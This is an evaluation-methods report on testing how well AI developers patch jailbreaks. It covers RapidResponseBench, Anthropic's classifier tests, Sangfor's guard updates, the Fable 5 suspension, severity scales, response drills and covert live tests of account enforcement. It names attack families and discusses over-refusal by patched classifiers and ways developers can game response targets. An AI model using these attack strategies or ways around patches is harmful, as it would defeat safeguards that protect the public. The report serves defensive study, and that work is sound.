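The benchmark covers six attack strategies: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. Each strategy has a variant that the researchers didn't use when adapting the defences. They applied the defences to GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used different harmful requests for training and testing, so a defence couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

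Fine-tuning the guard on one example per strategy cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on the variants. If half of the attacks of each kind had succeeded before the patch, 0.2% of those using the same strategies and 3.2% of those using variants would succeed after it. Both are large improvements, but an attacker who switched to a variant would be 16 times as likely to succeed as one who didn't.

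Much of the benefit came from the generated attacks. Without them, the fine-tuned guard let through 12% of attacks across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 generated attacks per strategy. Using a more capable model to write the attacks also helped the fine-tuned guard, though not consistently.

These are early results on models more than two years old, and the benchmark leaves out several difficulties a developer would face. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, and they gave the defences an example of every strategy in the test. If a developer noticed only three of six equally common strategies, even a 99.6% reduction on those three would cut overall attack success by only about half, unless the patch also helped against the other three.

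The attackers in the benchmark also don't adapt to the patch, because the researchers chose the variants in advance. Some variants are mild. The variant of many-shot jailbreaking, for instance, is a longer version of the same attack. A real attacker can keep changing an attack until it works. The researchers had to do a little of this themselves, because the guard initially stopped every many-shot attack until they modified it. They acknowledge that people who know how a developer makes its patches might design attacks around them.

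The evidence on wrongly refused requests is weak too. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations from which filters had removed inappropriate content. Refusals rose only slightly with the fine-tuned guard. But they had also trained the guard on WildChat conversations, and they acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result.

Tests on ordinary chats can also miss a rise in refusals in fields where harmless and harmful work look alike. Suppose 1 in 100 chats is an advanced biology question, and a patch raises the refusal rate for those questions from 18% to 22%. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.04 percentage points, or one extra refusal in 2,500 chats. A test on 1,000 ordinary chats would probably miss the change, but biologists would likely notice it.

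### Anthropic's test on red-team data

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report includes a test of the same method on attacks by people. The test used about 16,000 prompts from red-teaming an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced. Anthropic split the prompts into two halves by date, generated variations on the earlier attacks and trained on them. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

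This test is more realistic than RapidResponseBench in one way, because the attackers were people trying to get past classifiers much like the ones Anthropic later deployed. Splitting the data by date also prevents the developer from training on later attacks. But the patch could draw on thousands of prompts, so the result doesn't show how well Anthropic could patch a jailbreak after seeing it once.

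Attackers tend to reuse whatever works, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the later prompts used strategies that were missing from the first half. The later attacks also targeted the unpatched classifiers. The 20-fold reduction therefore applies only to attackers who don't adapt to the patch.

The patched classifier also wrongly blocked more questions from GPQA-bio, the biology part of a set of graduate-level science questions. The share rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks the classifier was probably blocking more general biology, and that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data could likely fix this, but doesn't report whether it tried. On a set of 100 questions, this increase would be only three or four extra refusals. An evaluator therefore needs a large set, and should run the same questions before and after the patch so that differences between questions don't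 obscure the change.

Anthropic has also changed the system since then. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes newer classifiers, which UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI helped to red-team. The 20-fold figure applies to the older design, and a patch to the newer one may generalise better or worse.

### Whether a patch helps against other kinds of attack

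A patch that covers variants of one strategy may do nothing against a different strategy. Some of the best evidence on this comes from a product in use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows six updates that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company, made to a guard that screens its customers' traffic. Sangfor made each update in response to a threat that the guard had let through. Three of the threats were jailbreak techniques and three were new categories of forbidden content, such as help with gambling.

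The researchers scored every version of the guard on all six threats, including those it hadn't yet learned about. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, with 100 as the maximum:

| Threat, in order of patching | Original guard | Just before its own patch | Just after its own patch | After all six patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
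| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play framing | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical obfuscation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each patch worked well on its own threat, and later patches barely weakened it. But the patches helped much less against threats introduced later. Five earlier patches together raised the score on mathematical obfuscation from 58.0 to 68.7, and the patch for that threat then raised it to 97.0.

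Extra training on known threats can make a guard worse against unknown ones. In the fifth round, an extra stage of training improved the guard's score on every threat it had learned, but lowered its score on mathematical obfuscation, which it hadn't been trained on, from 73.2 to 68.7. This is only one case, but it's a good reason to test on unfamiliar attacks after every change.

The patches generalised better to other attacks that used the same technique. The researchers reproduced one published attack for each of the three jailbreak techniques and left these attacks out of training. The final guard scored between 92 and 97 on them. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the team chose these six threats from 15 that arose in two months, so the overall success rate could overstate how well the system works. Sangfor's system closed 14 of the 15 by its own standard and passed the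 other, an attack in a language with little training data, to staff.

Other defences may generalise to new attacks more easily. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests one that adjusts selected attention heads, which are components inside the protected model. It rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks when its harmful training examples were all plain requests with no jailbreak, and 96.6% when it was trained on three families of attack. Anthropic also says that training against one category of jailbreak can help against entirely new ones. An evaluator can't assume either result holds for a different system without testing that system.

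### A protocol for testing a patch

Suppose a developer patches a single jailbreak, and the evaluator gets these illustrative results:

| Test | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Same jailbreak with new harmful requests | 60% succeed | 1% succeed |
| Variants prepared in advance | 50% succeed | 5% succeed |
| Other attack families, absent from training | 40% succeed | 36% succeed |
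| Worst result among 12 earlier fixes | 2% succeed | 9% succeed |
| Harmless requests near the boundary | 10% refused | 16% refused |
| Ordinary chats | 0.3% refused | 0.3% refused |

The developer could cite only the top and bottom rows and claim to have cut attack success by 98% without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The other rows show that the patch barely helps against other attacks, has partly undone an earlier fix and refuses legitimate specialists more often.

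To test a patch on other families of attack, the evaluator has to keep whole families out of the training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) does this by training on all but one type of jailbreak, testing on the missing type, and repeating this for five types. The evaluator can also split the attacks by date, as in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025), where the four unseen attacks were all published that year. A new attack can still work much like an old one, so the evaluator should group attacks by how they work and settle the groups before seeing any results. The developer shouldn't know which families are in the test.

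The number of attack families tested matters more than the number of prompts in each. If a defence stops all six of six held-out families, the 95% upper confidence limit still allows for failure on up to 39% of families. Even that limit assumes the six are a random sample of future attacks, which they can't be.

Next, testers should try to get around the patch. They should have the original jailbreak, a general description of how the developer makes its patches, and a version of the patched system that stays unchanged during the test. The evaluator records how long they take to get the harmful requests answered again. If finding the original jailbreak took 40 hours and getting around the patch takes 20 minutes, the patch has achieved very little, whatever it scored on the prepared variants. Allowing the testers' new attacks into later training only through the normal patching process prevents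 the developer from tuning the safeguards to one group of testers.

Harmless requests near the boundary should resemble the attacks in subject or form. For example, Ming and colleagues included content that discourages gambling among their harmless training examples, so the guard couldn't learn to block the whole subject. An evaluator can build a test the same way, but different people should write its requests. For a patch against a biological jailbreak, working biologists could supply questions from their own research.

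The evaluator should also report refusals of harmless requests separately from detection. On the role-play threat, Sangfor's original guard had an F1 score of 84 even though it wrongly blocked 67% of harmless messages. After the patch, it blocked 1.7% of them. The choice of harmless requests matters just as much. In the plain-request test above, *AttentionSwitch* reports a benign pass rate of 98.5% and an over-refusal rate of 10.3%. A 98.5% pass rate means only 1.5% were refused, so the two figures must come from different sets of requests. Publishing only the first figure would make the defence look much less restrictive than it can be.

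### Checking that old fixes still work

Training a classifier on new attacks can make it miss old ones it used to catch. Software developers usually guard against this kind of problem with regression tests, which rerun old checks after every change. For jailbreaks, the evaluator reruns every attack the developer has already patched, along with new variants of each. The variants are important because a classifier may still catch the exact wording of an old attack even if it no longer catches a reworded version.

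The timing of the test matters too. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated one guard against ten types of attack in turn, and it blocked every test prompt of each type. They conclude that the guard also stays effective against earlier attacks. But as they describe the test, they measured each type straight after its own update, so the results don't show whether later updates weakened the guard against the first type. To find out, they would need to rerun all ten tests after the last update.

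Sangfor builds this check into its release rule. The guard can go live only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The company also retrains each version from the same starting model on examples of all the threats so far, which probably explains why the old fixes held up. But the rule compares each version only with the one before, so a fix from the first round could lose 5 points in each of the next five rounds, 25 in total, without breaking the rule. The evaluator should also compare each score with the guard's score when that fix first went live.

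Anthropic ran a similar check before its 2025 release. It replayed attacks from an early system's bug bounty that had extracted at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This is reassuring about those attacks, but the developer should report the worst result as well as the average.

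The evaluator also needs to check where a patch's examples come from. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can corrupt the generated training data so that a patched classifier blocks harmless requests or misses jailbreaks. Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat before training starts, partly to make such tampering harder.

### Including patches in a longer evaluation

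A red-teaming exercise can understate how useful the daily patches in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues would be in practice. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak can work through the whole list of harmful requests in an afternoon, before the next patch. Someone building a weapon would need to do other work between questions, so they might get only a few answers before the jailbreak stopped working.

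Clymer and colleagues trigger a patch after 24 hours or after a tester has fulfilled a set number of requests, whichever comes first. That number is the most answers a misuser could benefit from in one day. In their example it is three, based on expert judgement.

Suppose the list has 60 requests and each takes five minutes with a working jailbreak. With no patches, a tester could finish in five hours. With a patch after every third answer, they would have to get around 19 patches. If each takes two hours to get around, the tester needs another 38 hours. If each patch blocks only the exact wording and takes five minutes to get around, the tester needs only about another hour and a half. The protection that patches provide therefore depends mostly on how well they generalise.

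The testers would also spend many hours waiting. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, so 19 patches would take roughly 28 to 51 hours, not counting any delay in deploying them. The developer shouldn't count this time as part of the testers' effort, because a misuser could work on the rest of the project while waiting.

The trigger can also make patching look more effective than it is. In the exercise, the developer knows as soon as a tester has fulfilled three requests, but it wouldn't know this on a live service. The evaluator should therefore let the developer patch only the attacks that its monitors flagged or that somebody reported. The number of requests also has to suit the threat. An attacker who is breaking into a network might use hundreds of answers in a day, so a limit of three would make the safeguards look far too strong.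 Clymer and colleagues leave threats that develop this quickly as an open problem.

If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the exercise produces few patches to measure, so Clymer and colleagues suggest evaluating patching separately. When one tester finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into many variants and gives each to a different tester. With 20 testers, the developer can observe 20 attempts to keep a jailbreak working instead of one, so the result depends much less on one person's skill or luck.

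But all 20 testers start from the same jailbreak, so their results are weak evidence of how well patches would work against a different one. The developer should repeat the exercise with jailbreaks from several families and report each result separately. If it used three jailbreaks with 20 testers each, and the patches stopped 18, 17 and 2 testers respectively, the combined success rate would be 62%, which would hide how little the patches did against the third jailbreak.

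## Timing the response to a reported jailbreak

Even a patch that generalises well protects nobody until it is deployed. The time developers report for patching a jailbreak depends heavily on when they start and stop measuring.

### Six timestamps

An evaluator should ask for these times for every jailbreak:

| Timestamp | What it records | Common substitute that flatters the developer |
|---|---|---|
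| First use | The earliest successful use that a log search can find | The date of the first report |
| First report | When a report or alert arrived, and when an employee first read it | The date somebody opened a ticket |
| Confirmation | When staff reproduced the jailbreak and judged how serious it was | None, but a dispute over severity can delay it |
| Interim restriction | When a temporary measure, such as stricter blocking, took effect | The date somebody approved the measure |
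| Fix live | When the fix was working on every route to the model | The date the first product received it |
| Fix verified by outsiders | When independent testers finished testing the live version | The date the developer's own tests passed |

Suppose somebody first uses a jailbreak on day 0. A researcher emails the developer about it on day 9, but nobody reads the email until day 12. Staff reproduce the jailbreak on day 13, restrict the affected capability on day 14 and release a fix on day 17. Outside testers confirm on day 24 that the fix works.

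The developer's staff noticed the problem on day 12 and fixed it on day 17, so the developer can truthfully announce a five-day patch. But that figure excludes the 12-day discovery lag, and people could use the jailbreak for all 17 days. The developer could also count from confirmation and claim four days, while the researcher who sent the email would count eight.

A partial fix leaves some exposure. Suppose people get 100 harmful answers a day through a jailbreak. A restriction on day 14 cuts this to 40 a day, a fix on day 17 cuts it to 5, and a second fix on day 47 stops the rest. People get 1,400 harmful answers before the restriction, 120 between the restriction and the first fix, and another 150 before the second fix. The evaluator should therefore report how often the jailbreak still works after each change, and treat the exposure window as open until the success rate falls below a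 limit set in advance.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented case so far is unusual because a government shut the model down before the developer had released a fix. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and has stronger safeguards. Only a small group of Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5.

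Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and applied export controls to Fable 5 and a second model on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

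Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, says the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time. Willison (2026), a blogger who ran a script to see when the model would stop answering, lost access at 9:59pm. The interim restriction therefore reached at least one user 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier to detect the technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't publish the rate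 before or after the change.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Mythos 5 returned first, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak justified the response. On 12 June Anthropic wrote that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It later reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. But Anthropic's first statement didn't mention exploit code, and Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block exploit development.

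CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), written while the model was still offline, says the jailbreak's severity is disputed. The administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS says the order came when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model". Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. CNAS blames the crisis partly on the lack of a standing process. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models and judge the risk.

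### How long the patch took

The published dates allow only some of the intervals to be worked out:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5 to suspension | Less than 4 days |
| Export controls imposed to controls lifted | 18 days |
| Release to return | 22 days |
| Anthropic learning of the technique to classifier ready | Unknown |

Anthropic doesn't say when it first learned of the technique or when the new classifier was ready. If the classifier was ready on 17 June, the patch took at most eight days from the model's release, and the other 13 days before the controls ended were spent on testing, negotiation or waiting. If it wasn't ready until 29 June, patching could account for nearly the whole suspension. The 22 days therefore don't establish how long Anthropic took to patch, or that the company missed its earlier estimate of one to ten days.

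The same gap makes it hard to judge CNAS's claim that Anthropic didn't act immediately. Anthropic may have had a few hours' or a couple of days' warning before the order. Either way, the suspension limited public exposure to less than four days, however long the patch took, but it also cut off all legitimate users.

Outside verification is incomplete too. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, which Anthropic's post doesn't claim. To settle this, CAISI would need to publish which version it tested, when, and how many attempts got through.

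Anthropic has some of the records needed to date the first use. It requires customers' data on Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. On 12 June, those records went back to the model's public release, but the earliest would have started to expire around 9 July.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. A shared scale could help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first and help governments decide when to step in. It has four criteria:

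- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff can raise the calculated level, for instance if a jailbreak has no near-term fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

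*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Anthropic intends to match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. For the most severe class, it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so even an immediate response would come after the harm had begun. The promise also applies only once severity is confirmed, which happened on day 13 in the illustrative case. If the developer and the person reporting the jailbreak disagree about its severity, as happened with Fable 5, confirmation may take some time.

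The most debatable part of the scale is its comparison with existing tools. If a jailbreak adds no capability beyond those tools, scoring stops and it rates CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but one that did so today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner already detects it.

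This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since blocking something that any attacker can get elsewhere prevents little harm. But it makes one developer's rating depend on other developers' safeguards. If three companies' models shared the same weakness, each company could point to the other two and rate the jailbreak of its own model at zero. None would have much reason to fix it first, although fixing all three might prevent significant harm. The rating also depends on who chooses the comparison tools. Based on Anthropic's account of its own tests, Amazon's technique would probably rate CJS-0, yet the government considered it serious enough to restrict the model.

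Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies that write the scale make the models it rates, and that the scale doesn't account for what a jailbroken model can access. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. CNAS's proposed criteria partly cover this, since they include whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for long tasks that the model carries out on its own.

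The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of a similar framework for use across companies. The framework scores each of four criteria from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and advises against relying on the framework during the comment period, which ends on 21 December. Developers using any scale should also keep timestamps for jailbreaks rated zero, because a later reviewer may disagree with the rating.

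### What developers have promised

In its 2025 plan, Anthropic expected adjusting its classifiers to take one to ten days, though this was an estimate and not a deadline. Under the same plan, a senior official had 30 days to investigate and correct any change that could seriously weaken the case for the safeguards. Once a new classifier was ready, deploying it could still take days.

Anthropic's 2026 promise for the most severe jailbreaks sets a shorter time than its 2025 estimate, but only for beginning temporary measures rather than finishing a fix. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, which should shorten the wait before somebody reads a report. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on how developers should respond to each level of severity, so a common commitment may follow.

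The evaluator can compare different developers' commitments by applying them all to the same case. In the illustrative case, a developer that promised a fix within seven days of receiving a report would have missed its target by a day, while a developer that promised a fix within five days of confirmation would have met its target with a day to spare. The first promise was harder to meet in this case, although it sounds slightly weaker.

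### What software patching suggests

Governments have set patching deadlines for ordinary software for years. In a directive of 10 June 2026, CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies to rank flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the flaw gives them. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets at least three of these criteria, compared with a historical average of two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026).

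CISA tested the rules on one agency's flaws and found that 1% would need fixing within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update. Ranking flaws therefore makes a short deadline more realistic, though a former CISA official doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet it. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, set 7 December 2026 as its deadline for adopting matching rules.

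Deadlines alone haven't worked well. An earlier CISA directive made agencies report their progress but didn't penalise them for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek. Among more than 13,000 organisations that Verizon studied in 2025, only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities were fully fixed, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days, CyberScoop reports.

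AI developers should be able to respond faster than software companies, because they can change a classifier for all users at once, while a software company has to wait for its customers to install an update. But a software patch usually removes the flaw, whereas a new classifier only makes the jailbreak less likely to work, so a 43-day median for software and a five-day median for jailbreaks aren't fully comparable.

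In some cases, CISA requires agencies to check whether an attacker got in before they applied the patch. This requirement would transfer easily to jailbreaks. After fixing one, a developer should search its logs for earlier successful uses and investigate the accounts involved. Otherwise it may not notice who had already used the jailbreak.

### Running a response drill

Serious jailbreaks may be too rare to show how quickly a developer usually responds, so the evaluator should also run drills. A red team can supply a real jailbreak that the developer hasn't patched, ideally one that unlocks something forbidden but not very dangerous. Only a few organisers should know about it beforehand. The rest of the drill could go like this:

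1. The organisers write down what counts as a fix, how many harmless requests it may block, and when they will stop the drill.
2. A tester reports the jailbreak through the public form, with the same amount of evidence that an outside researcher would give.
3. The response team confirms the problem, decides on an interim restriction and builds a fix. The organisers take the times from system logs, because people's recollections tend to be tidier.
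4. Testers try the jailbreak on every route to the model after each change.
5. Outside testers receive a fixed version of the patch and try variants, while another group tests harmless requests.
6. The team practises withdrawing the patch, in case it blocks too much legitimate work.

The time of day can matter more than the quality of the engineering. Here are illustrative results from two drills:

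| Stage | Report sent on Tuesday at 10am | Report sent on Saturday at 2am |
|---|---|---|
| Report arrives to employee reads it | 0.5 hours | 31 hours |
| Employee reads it to confirmation | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Confirmation to fix live | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| Total | 23.5 hours | 58 hours |

Most of the difference comes from the time the report sat unread. If somebody had read it within half an hour on Saturday, the total time would have fallen to 27.5 hours. Training classifiers faster would have helped much less.

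At least one drill should test whether the developer can restrict access narrowly, for example by blocking one capability, one country or every unverified user within an hour. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't separate users by nationality, and a drill might have revealed that problem before an order arrived.

A handful of drills can't establish that a developer will almost always meet its target. If it meets the target in ten out of ten drills, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 26%, even assuming the drills resemble real cases. Drills may well be easier than real cases, since the organisers know the jailbreak is genuine and can stop the exercise if something goes wrong.

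### How developers can game a target

A developer under pressure to meet a response-time target can start the clock late or stop it at a partial fix. It can also block an entire subject within minutes, which meets almost any deadline but shuts out legitimate users.

Moving difficult cases into another category is harder to spot. Anthropic's 2025 plan reasonably separates quick adjustments from long-term work on deeper flaws, but a developer could use that distinction to reclassify any jailbreak it hadn't fixed by day 10 as a deeper flaw, then report that it had made every quick fix on time. The evaluator should require the developer to choose the category when the jailbreak is confirmed and keep the case under its original target.

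The median time to patch looks too short if it leaves out jailbreaks that haven't been patched yet, just as discovery lags look too short if they leave out unnoticed cases. A developer could also patch five rewordings of one jailbreak separately and count them as five jailbreaks, which would add four quick fixes to its record.

To check for these practices, the evaluator needs the full log of reports, including those the developer rejected, merged or rated as harmless. Independent reviewers can then re-rate the severity of a random sample without seeing the original ratings or how long each fix took. If they rate many of the slow cases as more severe than the developer did, the developer may have lowered ratings to avoid missing its deadlines.

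## Running covert tests on the live system

In a covert live test, authorised testers open accounts on the real service and behave like misusers, without the knowledge of the staff who monitor, review and ban accounts. This can show whether the developer would notice misuse unaided, which a response drill can't do because it starts when somebody reports a jailbreak. The test covers sign-up, monitoring, human review and bans together, including any delays between them. Overt red-teaming often leaves out bans, as UK AISI's work with OpenAI did.

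OpenAI's GPT-5.5 System Card reports no test of bans either. More useful precedents come from other fields where officials or sellers must decide whether a customer is genuine.

### Undercover purchases of radioactive material

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested who can get a licence for radioactive materials. The materials have medical and industrial uses, but terrorists could put them in a "dirty bomb", which spreads them with ordinary explosives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most US states issue the licences.

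In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented a company with only a postal box and got a licence for it within a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting*. A senator told the newspaper that nobody at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had checked whether the company was legitimate.

GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a second test, conducted after the NRC tightened its procedures. Investigators set up three fictitious companies, leased an office for each and left the offices empty. Two regulators visited the premises and refused a licence. In the third case, the official accepted the investigators' assurances and granted a licence.

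Two refusals in three attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for the refusal rate, so the test was nearly useless for estimating how often regulators would catch a fake company, but much better for finding what went wrong. White (2016) explains on the NRC's blog that the two offices that refused had followed every step of the procedure, while the office that granted the licence had skipped some.

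For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged a licence and ordered material from two American vendors, both of which shipped it. The investigators inspected and then refused each delivery, so the material never left the control of the vendor or shipper. The NRC agrees that the operation never put the public at risk.

GAO bought radioactive material in a category 3 quantity, on a scale of five where category 1 is the most dangerous. Vendors selling category 1 or 2 quantities must verify the buyer's licence with the regulator or through an official system. GAO didn't test that stricter check, though it noted that someone could reach a category 2 quantity by combining several smaller purchases. Similarly, an AI developer that tests only with mild misuse would learn little about its monitoring for biological weapons.

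Two of the three recommendations from 2016 were still open in March 2026. The NRC's commissioners had failed to agree on a rule requiring vendors to verify category 3 licences.

### Posing as customers of thousands of firms

Criminals can use shell companies, which have no real business, to hide who owns money. International rules require authorities to be able to trace the real owner, so firms that set up companies should check their customers' identities. In the Global Shell Games experiment, researchers posed as consultants and emailed such firms to ask what setting up a company would cost and which documents it would require.

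Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report the results of both rounds. The first, in 2010–11, made 7,146 approaches to 3,773 firms:

| Outcome | Approaches | Share of approaches | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | 61% | |
| Refusal | 747 | 10% | 27% |
| Firm asked for photo ID | 1,418 | 20% | 51% |
| Firm offered a company without ID | 616 | 9% | 22% |

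The failure rate is 9% if silence counts as a success and 22% if it doesn't. A firm that didn't reply may have been suspicious, too busy or uninterested in foreign customers. In the United States, 78% of approaches got no reply, but 42% of the replies offered a company without asking for ID. Similarly, an AI evaluator's test account may stop working because a payment card was declined, and the evaluator should report such accounts separately from bans.

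The researchers randomly assigned customer profiles, some of which should have looked riskier than others. Firms treated risky and ordinary customers much the same, which a simple failure rate wouldn't have revealed. The wording of a request can also affect the outcome. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) found that firms were less likely to reply, and less likely to follow the rules, when the email mentioned legal penalties. Testers should therefore keep to a script and vary only what they mean to study.

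Official assessments poorly predicted what firms did. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared the behaviour of 1,639 firms with official ratings of their countries on three relevant rules. Ratings on two of the rules predicted almost nothing, and ratings on the third explained less than 4% of the variation. Findley and colleagues later found a stronger relationship when they compared whole jurisdictions using a broader index of regulation, but the index still explained only 17% of the variation.

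In the second round (2020–21), 10% of approaches led to an offer without ID. The mix of firms had changed, so the researchers put little weight on the difference from the first round. An AI developer that repeats a covert test should keep some probes identical so it can tell whether its enforcement has improved.

A test of gene-synthesis companies had a more alarming result. Esvelt (2024), a biologist, told a US Senate committee that his team, with the FBI's approval, had used a pseudonym to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers. Thirty-six shipped DNA. The 95% confidence interval for the share of providers that would refuse such an order is about 1% to 18%.

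These studies tested many firms a few times each, so they measure how an industry behaves. An AI developer testing itself has to send many probes to its own company, and its staff may notice a pattern.

### How European banks keep a test secret

The European Central Bank's scheme for testing financial firms, TIBER-EU, is a closer model because the firm agrees to the test. Hired testers imitate real attackers on the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires that the staff who defend those systems not know about the test. A small "control team" inside the firm manages it, and a test manager from a public authority can refuse to certify the test if anyone breaks the secrecy.

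The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping the control team as small as possible. Its leader needs the authority to run the test and direct access to senior management. The team also has to find out what the defenders have detected while staying out of their work. By the guidance's estimates, the whole process takes 60 to 63 weeks, including 24 for preparation. Firms normally repeat it about every three years, which would be far too infrequent for an AI developer that changes its safeguards every few weeks.

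When testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the next layer. An AI developer could do this too. If identity verification stopped every tester, the control team could supply verified accounts and see whether the monitors work. This help has to be logged, or the results will exaggerate how far an attacker could get.

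### A procedure for an AI service

A covert test of account enforcement could follow these steps:

1. **Get written authority.** A senior executive signs a document that names the testers, the dates, the routes to the model and the permitted tasks. Lawyers review it before anyone opens an account.
2. **Choose who will know.** The informed group needs someone who can stop the test, a lawyer and an engineer who can see the review queue but doesn't work on it. It keeps a sealed list of the test accounts.
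3. **Write harmless proxy tasks.** These should look like prohibited activity to monitors and reviewers without helping anyone do harm. For example, testers could ask for phishing emails aimed at an invented company whose mailboxes they control.
4. **Build realistic histories.** An account that opens with a prohibited request may be unusually easy to catch. Testers should use the accounts normally beforehand, for about as long as past abusers did.
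5. **Add matched benign accounts.** Each has a similar age, subject and level of activity to a test account, but a legitimate purpose, such as preparing a lesson on recognising phishing.
6. **Set stop rules.** The group pauses the test if staff are about to contact the police, if a real emergency needs the same reviewers, or if a tester receives dangerous information.
7. **Log every stage.** The log records when each account passed sign-up, triggered a flag, reached a reviewer and lost access, and whether its user managed to return.
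8. **Tell the staff afterwards.** Testers and reviewers go through the timeline together, as in TIBER-EU's "replay exercise". GAO published its 2022 findings but kept details that could help a criminal for a restricted version.

Writing good proxies is probably the hardest step. Before the test, the engineer can run the proxy conversations through an offline copy of the monitor and compare their risk scores with those of past abusive accounts. If the past cases scored around 90 out of 100 and the proxies score 60, the monitor could miss the proxies and still catch real abuse.

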